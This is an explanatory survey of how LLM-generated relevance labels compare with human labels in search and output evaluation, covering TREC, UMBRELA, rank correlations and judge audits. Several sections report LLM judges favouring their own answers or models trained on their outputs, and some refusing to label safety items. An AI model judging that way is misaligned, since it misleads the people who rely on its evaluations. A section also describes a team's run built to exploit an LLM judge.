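In search evaluation, people or an LLM grade how relevant documents are to a query. Each search system's score is usually computed directly from these grades, without a trained evaluator, so researchers can see how imperfect labels affect the ranking of systems. LLM labels often produce nearly the same ranking as human labels, even though the two disagree about many individual documents. But agreement is weakest among the best systems, and it can fail when a system uses an LLM similar to the one that supplies the labels.

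### How a TREC evaluation works

Much academic search evaluation follows the model of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST organises every year. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes one part of the 2024 evaluation. The organisers took 301 queries, called topics, from recent Bing searches, and 19 teams searched a collection of about 114 million passages for each topic. The teams submitted 77 runs, each consisting of one system version's ranked lists of passages for all the topics.

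Nobody can label 114 million passages for each topic, so the organisers pool the results. They take the top 20 passages from every run and remove duplicates, which in 2024 left about 360 passages for an average topic. An assessor then gives each passage a grade:

- 0 if it has nothing to do with the query
- 1 if it seems related but contains no part of an answer
- 2 if it contains at least a partial answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material
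- 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains at least a partial answer

Passages outside the pool usually count as 0.

The most common score based on these grades is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list. One version is

DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

where g_i is the grade of the passage at position i. Suppose a topic has three passages, P, Q and R, with human grades of 3, 0 and 2. System A returns them in the order P, Q, R, so its DCG is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4.0. The best order, P, R, Q, has a DCG of 4.26, so system A's nDCG is 0.94. System B returns Q, R, P and gets 0.65. Averaging nDCG over the topics gives each system one score, and these scores give the ranking.

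To compare LLM labels with human labels, researchers score all the runs with each set and calculate the system-level tau between the two rankings.

### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Arabzadeh and Clarke trace the usual minimum of 0.9 for tau to Ellen Voorhees's work on disagreement between assessors. Voorhees ranked the systems from TREC-6, held in 1997, with the official labels and again with an independent set of labels. The two rankings had a tau of 0.8956, although the kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.52. By this standard, LLM labels with a tau of 0.9 change the ranking no more than a second group of human assessors would. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that about 5% of the pairs of systems switch order.

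Fairly poor labels could reach this threshold if many of the systems were weak, and labels from two groups of people might fall short of it if the systems were similar. A better standard would be the tau between the system rankings produced by two groups of people labelling the same topics. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have the budget or time for a second group, and they acknowledge that their study lacks this important point of reference.

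### The case for replacing assessors

Microsoft has used LLMs alongside expert labellers for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's labelling method. Its prompt defines the four relevance grades and lists what GPT-4o should consider: the intent behind the query, how well the passage matches that intent, and how trustworthy the passage is. GPT-4o then returns a single grade with no explanation.

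For the 2024 test, NIST assessors labelled 27 topics without seeing UMBRELA's grades. Because the organisers had released the topics only a few weeks before the deadline, GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training. The rankings based on the two sets of labels matched closely:

| Score used to rank the runs | Tau, averaged over topics first | Average tau within a topic |
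|---|---|---|
| nDCG, top 20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG, top 100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall, top 100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Recall is the share of known relevant passages that a system finds. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring whole runs.

The last column shows that this conclusion does not extend to single topics. For nDCG over the top 20, the two sets of labels put about 78% of pairs of runs in the same order on an average topic, ignoring ties, compared with about 95% when scores are averaged over 27 topics. In Upadhyay and colleagues' random samples of topics, the system-level tau averaged 0.768 with nine topics and 0.811 with 18. An LLM can label all 301 topics, which no team of assessors on a normal budget could do. More topics would further reduce the random error in the ranking, but not any bias.

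They also tested two ways of combining people and the LLM. In one, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded 0, which cut their work by about 40%. In the other, they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Neither method produced a system ranking noticeably closer to the fully manual one than UMBRELA's labels alone did. But each method covered a different set of about 30 topics, so the comparison is too rough to show that human help is useless.

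### Low agreement on labels, high agreement on rankings

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) describes the LLMJudge challenge, which collected 42 sets of LLM labels for the same query-passage pairs, about 4,400 of them, from TREC 2023. Eight teams and the organisers produced the labels, using methods that ranged from a simple prompt to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3. According to Arabzadeh and Clarke, no group's kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.45, and all but one of the submissions were below 0.4. Rahmani and colleagues nevertheless found that many of the label sets ranked the search systems consistently, even though some sets were much more lenient than others.

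*TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) shows an even sharper contrast between agreement on labels and agreement on system rankings. In its method, one LLM writes a grading rubric and another applies it. On three TREC collections, the kappa between the resulting labels and human labels was only 0.20 to 0.25. With Llama 3.3 70B as the labeller, the tau between the nDCG system rankings from LLM labels and those from human labels was 0.85 to 0.92.

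The example with three passages shows how this can happen. Suppose an LLM grades P, Q and R as 3, 1 and 3 instead of 3, 0 and 2, so that two of the three grades are too high. System A's nDCG is now 0.95 and system B's is 0.81, so the gap has narrowed, but A still ranks above B.

Unweighted kappa exaggerates the problem here because it counts a 3 in place of a 2 as a complete disagreement. Much of the disagreement between UMBRELA and the NIST assessors was of this kind. Both gave 263 passages a 3, but UMBRELA also gave a 3 to 384 passages that the assessors graded 2. If a labeller is equally generous to every system's passages, all the systems' scores rise and their order mostly stays the same. Averaging over topics also removes much of the random error.

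Some disagreements were about what the query meant. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agree with UMBRELA. Another passage described the Roman general Marius accurately without naming him. UMBRELA inferred who it was about and graded it 3, while the assessor graded it 0. The LLM made inferences that the assessor did not accept more often than the reverse.

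Labels that agree better with human labels do not necessarily rank search systems better. In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 3,900 human labels for conversational search. On held-out passages, the model's kappa with human labels was 0.53 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.21 for ChatGPT with one example in its prompt. Yet the two models' labels ranked 28 search systems about equally well, with a tau for nDCG over the top five results of 0.772 for the fine-tuned model and 0.778 for ChatGPT.

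### Classifiers trained for a single topic

A search evaluation can also use a trained evaluator. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained a separate classifier for each topic. They started with monoT5, a small model already trained to rank passages, and fine-tuned a set of extra weights for each topic on 64 to 256 human labels from one assessor. Each classifier learns what that assessor counts as relevant to that topic, and they do not intend it for other topics.

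The comparison of the classifiers with prompted LLMs uses TREC data from 2020. Every ranking in the table is based on an initial set of human labels for each topic and the method's labels for the remaining passages. Rho is Spearman's correlation with the ranking from human labels alone, calculated within each topic and then averaged.

| Source of the remaining labels | Alpha with human labels | Rho, nDCG top 10 | Rho, nDCG top 50 |
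|---|---|---|---|
| All counted as non-relevant | −0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, UMBRELA prompt | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-Next, UMBRELA prompt with eight examples | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Classifier, 64 human labels | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Classifier, 256 human labels | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The classifiers agreed with the assessors far better than any of the prompted LLMs did; the LLMs' alphas ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The classifiers were also slightly better at ranking systems over the top ten results, and more clearly better over the top 50, where the systems returned more passages without an original human label.

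Gienapp and colleagues argue that system rankings are robust even to poor labels, so a high rank correlation is weak evidence that the labels are good. Their main example is the first row, where every remaining passage is counted as non-relevant. Alpha was below zero, but rho was still 0.70 when they ranked systems by precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant) over the top 50. The example is weaker than it looks, because the initial human labels stayed in place and probably account for much of that correlation. For nDCG over the top ten, rho was only 0.33.

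The experiment also does not show whether human labels are better than LLM labels for training a classifier, because the classifiers and the prompted LLMs differ in model, method and the amount of information they have about each topic. Training monoT5 on GPT-4o's labels for the same passages would isolate the effect of the labels. It might also explain the LLMs' low alphas, since Gienapp and colleagues suspect that much of the LLMs' error comes from an overly generous relevance threshold.

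The classifiers solve the problem of unlabelled passages. A new system often finds relevant passages outside the original pool, and its score drops because they count as non-relevant. Having an LLM label only these passages can introduce bias. If the LLM is more lenient than the assessors, the new system's passages are graded more generously than those of older systems. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that filling such gaps could strongly favour or penalise a new system, depending on the LLM, and that the effect grew with the number of missing labels. They recommend having the LLM label the whole pool instead.

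### Programs in place of repeated LLM calls

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) have Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python grading programs for each topic, based on the query and the official guidelines. If the query asks when the Salvation Army began, each program checks for a mention of the organisation, then for a founding date, and then estimates how much of the passage deals with other things. A fixed formula turns each program's results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down. The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic to write and can then label any number of passages without further LLM calls.

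In an optional version, the LLM also sees 16 passages for the topic with their human grades. The study compares both versions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a prompted judge, with Gienapp and colleagues' classifier and with several crude methods. Here are some of the results for two TREC collections, with alpha for agreement on labels and tau for agreement on the ranking of runs:

| Source of labels | Alpha, 2019 | Tau, 2019 | Alpha, 2020 | Tau, 2020 |
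|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, no human labels | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Programs, 16 human labels per topic | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet 5.5, one passage at a time | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifier, 16 human labels per topic | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Word-based classifier trained on Sonnet's labels | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
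| BM25 word matching | 0.15 | −0.56 | 0.06 | −0.17 |

The last three rows are a better test of whether rankings stay accurate when labels are poor. Embedding similarity, which grades a passage by how close its vector is to the query's, produced poor labels but still ranked the runs fairly well. The word-based classifier's labels were only slightly worse in 2019, yet its ranking of the runs was almost unrelated to the human one. BM25, a standard formula for matching query words, tended to reverse the human ranking because it gives its highest grades to the passages that BM25-like search systems retrieve, which moves those systems to the top. Rankings can therefore stay accurate despite many labelling errors if the errors affect all systems about equally, but not if they favour one kind of system. Alpha alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error.

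The word-based classifier was also trained on LLM labels and fails badly, but the labels are probably not the cause. It was a simple logistic regression shared across all topics, and the study includes no version trained on human labels for comparison.

The programs did less well on longer documents. On a collection of COVID-19 research, their alpha was 0.51 without human labels, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet when it graded passages in lists. They can also miss answers that are worded differently. For a query about "cold bridging", every program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge" and rejected a passage that explained the idea without using any such phrase.

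With 16 labels per topic, the programs agreed with the assessors better than Gienapp and colleagues' classifiers did on all seven collections, though the difference was not always significant. The classifiers did better with 64 or more labels per topic, which was their original setting. Agichtein and colleagues caution that the classifiers could have gained much of their very high alphas in that setting just by learning each topic's share of relevant passages, which varied from 0% to 100%. On the 28 topics with more than 50 relevant passages, the 64-label classifier's alpha fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

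The 16 labels were also a favourable selection, because the experimenters took equal numbers from each grade. An assessor can't do this before labelling the passages. Using the top three BM25 results instead, which an assessor could easily do, raised alpha by at most 0.03.

### When the verdict depends on the measure

Most of these comparisons rank systems by nDCG, but the match between human and LLM rankings can differ considerably under another measure. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested this on Brazilian legal documents in *NORMASTCU*. Four auditors from Brazil's federal court of accounts graded 812 query-document pairs from 0 to 2, and the average of their grades, rounded to a whole number, became the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then graded the same pairs, each with two prompts.

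The table shows the tau between the reference ranking of 15 search systems and the ranking from each source of labels. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on the position of the first relevant document. A system scores 1 on a query if that document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Source of labels | Precision, top 10 | Recall, top 10 | nDCG, top 10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
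| Six combinations of LLM and prompt | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Auditor 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Auditor 2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Auditor 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Auditor 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Most of the LLM set-ups meet the 0.9 standard for nDCG and MRR, but none meets it for precision or recall. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend LLM labels for nDCG and MRR only. Each query had only about 6.5 relevant documents, so changing one label could change recall a lot. UMBRELA did much better on recall in 2024, but that was recall over the top 100 results, on topics with many more relevant passages.

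But MRR is not always a safe choice. On the LLMJudge data, Dewan and colleagues found a rho of 0.96 for nDCG with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.34 for MRR. Evaluators therefore need to check whether LLM labels are good enough for the measure they will report.

The LLMs' rankings were often closer to the reference than those of auditors 2 and 4, which Fernandes and colleagues take as a reason to consider an LLM when only one annotator is available. The comparison is less favourable to the LLMs than it seems, because those two auditors left 99 and 87 pairs unlabelled, which probably distorted their rankings, while each LLM labelled every pair. However, the auditors had an advantage because each auditor's grades formed part of the reference.

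The LLM with the most accurate labels did not produce the best ranking of search systems. With the simpler prompt, DeepSeek overrated documents by 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5 mini. But when systems were ranked by nDCG, DeepSeek's labels gave a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5 mini's.

### Agreement among the best systems

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and LLM labels are least reliable for that comparison. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the UMBRELA results from 2024. Tau between the rankings from LLM and human labels was 0.89 over all the systems but only 0.51 over the 20 that ranked highest under human labels. About 24% of the pairs among those 20 were therefore in opposite orders in the two rankings. The system in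 first place under UMBRELA's labels was fifth under human labels.

The newer program judges are also less reliable at ordering the best runs. On the 2022 TREC collection, the programs without human labels had a tau of 0.88 over all runs but 0.24 over the ten best. They ordered 28 of the 45 pairs of top runs correctly, compared with about 22 or 23 by guessing. With 16 human labels per topic, they ordered 38 correctly. Agichtein and colleagues say that all the automatic methods they compared ordered the best runs less reliably than the full set.

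Part of this drop would occur with any labels, because the best systems are similar and small errors can reverse their order. The 2024 human ranking is also uncertain, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, because it came from only 27 topics. A second group of assessors might have disagreed with the first about many of the top 20 systems. A tau of 0.51 shows that LLM labels are a poor basis for declaring a new best system, but we won't know how much better human labels would be until someone measures that disagreement. Measures such as tau-AP help reveal the problem because they give more weight to the top of a ranking.

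### When the judge is also part of the system

Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the UMBRELA study, objects to LLM labels on more basic grounds. In a passage that Clarke and Dietz quote, he writes that "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." An LLM that can grade passages can also rank them. If its grades define what is relevant, the best possible search system returns the passages the LLM grades highest. A system that found good passages the LLM had misjudged would lose points for them, so the evaluation could never show that a system was better than the judge.

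Human assessors also make mistakes, and a system loses points when it is right and the assessor is wrong. However, any team can add an LLM to its search system, which it can't do with the assessors.

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo submitted a run designed to exploit the 2024 evaluation. They pooled the results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade the passages and compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked the passages by its judgments. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human labels. Keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret might not have prevented this, because the team took its grading prompt from earlier research, though it used the same LLM as UMBRELA.

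Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA honestly, as a last step to reorder its results. Judged by human labels, this consistently improved the systems. But the evaluation became much less informative:

| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

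Twelve systems had a nearly perfect nDCG, above 0.95, under UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the top five systems was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order. With so few pairs, this could easily be chance.

The inflated scores are clear evidence of circularity. The lower tau values are harder to interpret, because reordering every system's results with the same labels also makes the systems more alike. The simulation is an extreme case, since it used exactly the same grades to build and test the systems.

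The problem may arise even when the ranker and the judge use different LLMs. Clarke and Dietz cite experiments by Balog and colleagues in which LLM judges showed "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". This resembles preference leakage, which the next section covers. Inserting the query into a passage also makes an LLM more likely to call the passage relevant, even when the rest is random words, according to work cited by Rahmani and colleagues.

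The main reply to these objections is that the overall tau in 2024 was still 0.89, even though some of the runs used LLM judgements, including the one designed to exploit the evaluation. But Clarke and Dietz predict that the agreement will get worse as more developers build LLM judges into their systems. Several of the high correlations reported since then cannot be used to test this prediction, because they come from older or simpler systems. Gienapp and colleagues used runs from 2020 for their comparison with LLMs, Agichtein and colleagues ranked runs from 2019 to 2022, and the 15 systems in the Brazilian study used word matching and embeddings. The most useful new evidence would be a comparison of human and LLM labels on search systems from 2026.

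Topic-specific classifiers avoid part of the problem because their labels come from people and a classifier for one topic is not useful as a general search tool. However, they are safe only if nobody uses them to build or train the systems under test. Program judges have a different risk: a developer who reads a published program could tune a system to its rules. Agichtein and colleagues did not test how much a system could gain this way.

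LLM labels can still be useful for building search systems despite the circularity problem. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reordering results with UMBRELA's labels improved the systems according to human judgments. The search company Qwant has also used LLM labels for training. In *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs*, Fitte-Rey, Amrouche and Deveaud (2025) fine-tuned LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 human-labelled examples, then used them to correct the labels in a much larger training set. Training on the corrected labels consistently improved the ranking models. The test labels for any system trained on LLM labels still need to come from people.

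## Where LLM labels agree with human labels and where they fail

Agreement between LLM and human labels varied across summaries, translations, chatbot answers and search results. Part of that variation is because the studies used different LLMs, prompts and coefficients. Audits that test the same LLMs on many tasks remove some of these differences. Most of these audits compare labels directly without training an evaluator, so they show where the labels are wrong but not how much worse an evaluator would be after training on them.

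### Twenty data sets and eleven LLMs

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, an early and broad audit unrelated to JudgeBench. They collected 20 data sets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged, and had 11 LLMs judge the same items, using the human annotators' instructions where they could. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for graded scores.

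GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 and an average rho of 0.50, but these averages hide large differences between tasks:

| What people judged | Coefficient | GPT-4o with people | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English-to-German translations (WMT 2020) | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |
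| Dialogue (Topical Chat) | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column compares one annotator's judgements with the combined judgements of all the annotators. Task difficulty explains only some of the variation. People agreed nearly as well about dialogue as about news summaries, but GPT-4o's rho was less than half as high for dialogue.

The best LLM also changed from task to task. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached a rho of 0.54 and GPT-4o reached 0.35. On LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows its instruction, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary pairs and 0.58 on pairs designed to mislead a judge, while Mixtral's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. A developer who picks a labeller for its good results on one kind of output may therefore get poor labels on another.

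LLM and human labels agreed least on safety. Some LLMs refused to judge or gave an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these responses with random labels. Random labels can pull kappa towards zero but are unlikely to make it clearly negative. All six LLMs that almost always gave valid responses had a negative kappa on DICES-990, so refusals can't fully explain the poor agreement.

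Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, on graded tasks, every LLM's labels agreed better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They suggest that non-experts and LLMs may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative. The two groups mostly judged different data sets, so the difference in agreement may come from the tasks.

Agreement was also better on text written by people than on text written by machines. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs favour machine-written text. But if an LLM overrated every machine-written summary by the same amount, its rho on those summaries would not change. Bias could explain the lower agreement only if it were stronger for some systems than for others. Alternatively, the machine-written texts may have been harder to judge.

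### A second test after correlation

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the chip company Nvidia, covers more LLMs but a narrower task. In it, 54 LLMs compared 1,994 answers with reference answers. Three trained annotators had scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 LLMs passed. The second test used kappa. Han and colleagues averaged each LLM's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' agreement among themselves:

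z = (kappa of the LLM − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

An LLM passed if z was above −1. Of the 27 that did, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range. These are some of the results near the boundary and at the top:

| LLM | Pearson's r | Kappa | z | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Passed |
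| Qwen3-30B | 0.846 | 0.780 | −0.04 | Passed |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Passed |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.823 | 0.754 | −1.31 | Failed |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Failed |

Mixtral 8x7B failed with a slightly higher kappa than Qwen2.5-32B because the human average and spread are recalculated for each LLM.

The second test can catch an LLM that orders answers well but is consistently too strict or too lenient.

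This is probably not what happened to most of the nine LLMs that failed. They had the lowest correlations of the 36, between 0.800 and 0.823, while every LLM that passed had at least 0.826. Raising the first threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 LLMs. The audit is therefore weaker evidence against relying on correlation than Han and colleagues suggest, although their point holds in principle.

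The four highest-scoring LLMs agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these LLMs' labels were more reliable than a single annotator's or failed to reflect subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

### Image judges that agree mainly with each other

Agreement was far lower when LLMs compared images. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, collected prompts that people had shared on social media and ran them through eight image systems. Five members of the research group ranked all eight outputs for 200 prompts. Three LLMs that can read images scored the same outputs, and Ge and colleagues compared each LLM's ranking with the human consensus:

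| LLM | Tau-b with the human consensus | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.083 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.045 | 52% |

Qwen's result was not significantly different from zero.

The five people agreed with each other moderately. Their coefficient of concordance, W, was 0.49, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For m raters without ties, W converts to the average Spearman correlation between two raters:

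average rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1) = (5 × 0.49 − 1)/4 = 0.36

Assuming normality, a rho of 0.36 corresponds to a tau of about 0.25. Two people therefore agreed with each other about twice as well as GPT-4o agreed with the consensus, even though a consensus is usually easier to match than one person. But the human standard was not very firm, since three graduate students agreed closely while two undergraduates had noticeably different preferences.

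Ge and colleagues broke ties in the LLMs' scores at random, which lowers tau. If a third of GPT-4o's pairs were ties, its tau over the remaining pairs would still be low, at about 0.18.

The LLMs' scores had Pearson correlations of 0.48 to 0.63 with each other. This suggests that the LLMs shared preferences that the people did not, although these correlations are not directly comparable with the tau values, partly because pooled scores also reflect prompt difficulty. The benchmark takes a majority vote of the three LLMs to reduce bias, but this cannot remove an error that all three make.

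When ranking whole systems, people and LLMs both put OpenAI's 4o Image Gen first and the early open model Anole last. Only 8 of the 28 pairs of systems differed by a statistically significant amount in the human rankings, so we can't tell from them whether the LLMs ordered the systems in between correctly.

### Questions the LLM cannot answer

LLMs make some labelling errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can recognise correct answers to questions they get wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six LLMs answered all 200 questions. Experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and five of the LLMs then judged them.

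In one task, the LLM had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives its kappa with the experts, depending on whether it had answered the question correctly itself:

| LLM and its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
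| Llama 3.3 70B, correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4, correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4, incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Using its own wrong answer as the reference made its judgments worse. Each verdict was already the majority of five attempts, so more attempts by the same LLM would probably not have helped.

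Giving the LLM judges a human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B was a better judge than the much larger GPT-4o was without a reference. Whether the reference was correct mattered more than whether a person had written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five LLMs' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 without a reference, and 0.21 with a human-written reference that contained a deliberate mistake.

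Krumdick and colleagues found errors or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions. They recommend that a person at least check LLM-written references.

Reference answers probably also explain part of the high agreement in Judge's Verdict, where the LLMs only had to compare each answer with a reference. Such results are little help to a developer who wants labels for questions without known answers.

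The LLMs in this experiment date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current LLMs would presumably do better. GPT-6 scores 93.1% on JudgeBench, so a strong LLM can probably now judge many difficult questions without a reference. But an LLM's labels would still be least reliable on the questions that are hardest for it, and these are often the questions that distinguish the best new models from each other.

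LLM labeling mistakes can be systematic. If an LLM regularly labels the same wrong method for lease accounting as correct, an evaluator trained on its labels can learn to do the same.

### Preference for related models

LLMs also tend to overrate their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that the LLMs they tested marked incorrect answers as correct more often when they had written the answers themselves. Human-written reference answers reduced this difference.

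The bias can extend to other models trained on an LLM's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the LLMs that had produced their training data as judges.

Their preference leakage score is the average over the two students of

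(W_own − W_mean) / W_mean

W_own is the student's win rate when the judge is the LLM that wrote its training data. W_mean is the average of its win rates under both LLM judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the result for this student is 20%. If there are no ties, the result is also 20% for the other student and for the pair.

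The table gives the scores averaged over two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Pair of LLMs | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in every pair that includes Gemini and almost absent in the other pair, so it may depend on how different the two LLMs' styles are. Because the score doesn't use human judgements, it shows that two judges disagree in the expected direction but not which one is wrong.

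In a smaller test that used human preferences, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models trained on its outputs more often than it made the opposite mistake, by 17.8 percentage points. Telling it to avoid the bias didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Li and colleagues found that leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the data generator. For Mistral students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini data, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when they were from older series. The score rose with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no clear safe level. Students trained on an LLM's preferences between answers, instead of on its answers, had a score of 5.2%.

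Much of the bias seems to come from style and formatting. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemini 2.0, rewriting the answers in a more neutral style lowered the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Many evaluators start from encoders like BERT, so an evaluator trained on a biased LLM's labels could easily learn to reward the same style.

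### What LLM test labels hide

Neither problem shows up in the test results if the same LLM labels both the training data and the test set. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 pairs of answers. It has the knowledge needed to judge 800 of them, and it labels 95% of those correctly. For the other 200, it picks the answer that sounds better, which is the right choice half the time. Overall, 86% of its labels are correct.

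Suppose also that one evaluator has learned to reproduce these labels exactly, and that another, trained on human labels, is right on 90% of all pairs. If the second evaluator's mistakes are independent of the LLM's, the two kinds of test label give opposite results:

| Evaluator | Agreement with LLM test labels | Agreement with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LLM labels | 100% | 86% |
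| Trained on human labels | 79% | 90% |

When the test labels come from an LLM, a better evaluator scores lower for being right where the LLM was wrong. A preference for related models is also hard to detect with these labels, because the evaluator and the LLM both favour the familiar style. Search evaluation has a similar circularity when a system improves its score by using the judge's own grades.

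Test labels from an unrelated LLM would reveal some of the stylistic bias, but not the mistakes that both LLMs make. The three image judges agreed with each other more closely than with people, even though they came from different companies.

### Test labels from deliberately good and bad outputs

Developers can also create outputs whose relative quality they already know, as in the earlier translation and fact-checking examples. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) did this for customer-service agents in airlines, banking, retail and telecoms. They had an agent do the same task twice, instructing it to perform at a different level (good, acceptable or bad) each time on one criterion, such as friendliness. They then labelled the conversation with the higher instructed level as the better one.

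Sometimes the instructions don't produce a visible difference, or they produce the wrong one. Two LLMs therefore compare each pair, and a pair is discarded if either LLM disagrees with its label. Six people, in two panels of three, checked a sample of 150 pairs:

| Stage | Pairs left | Labels matching the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 73.3% |
| After the first LLM | 114 | 84.2% |
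| After both LLMs | 104 | 84.6% |

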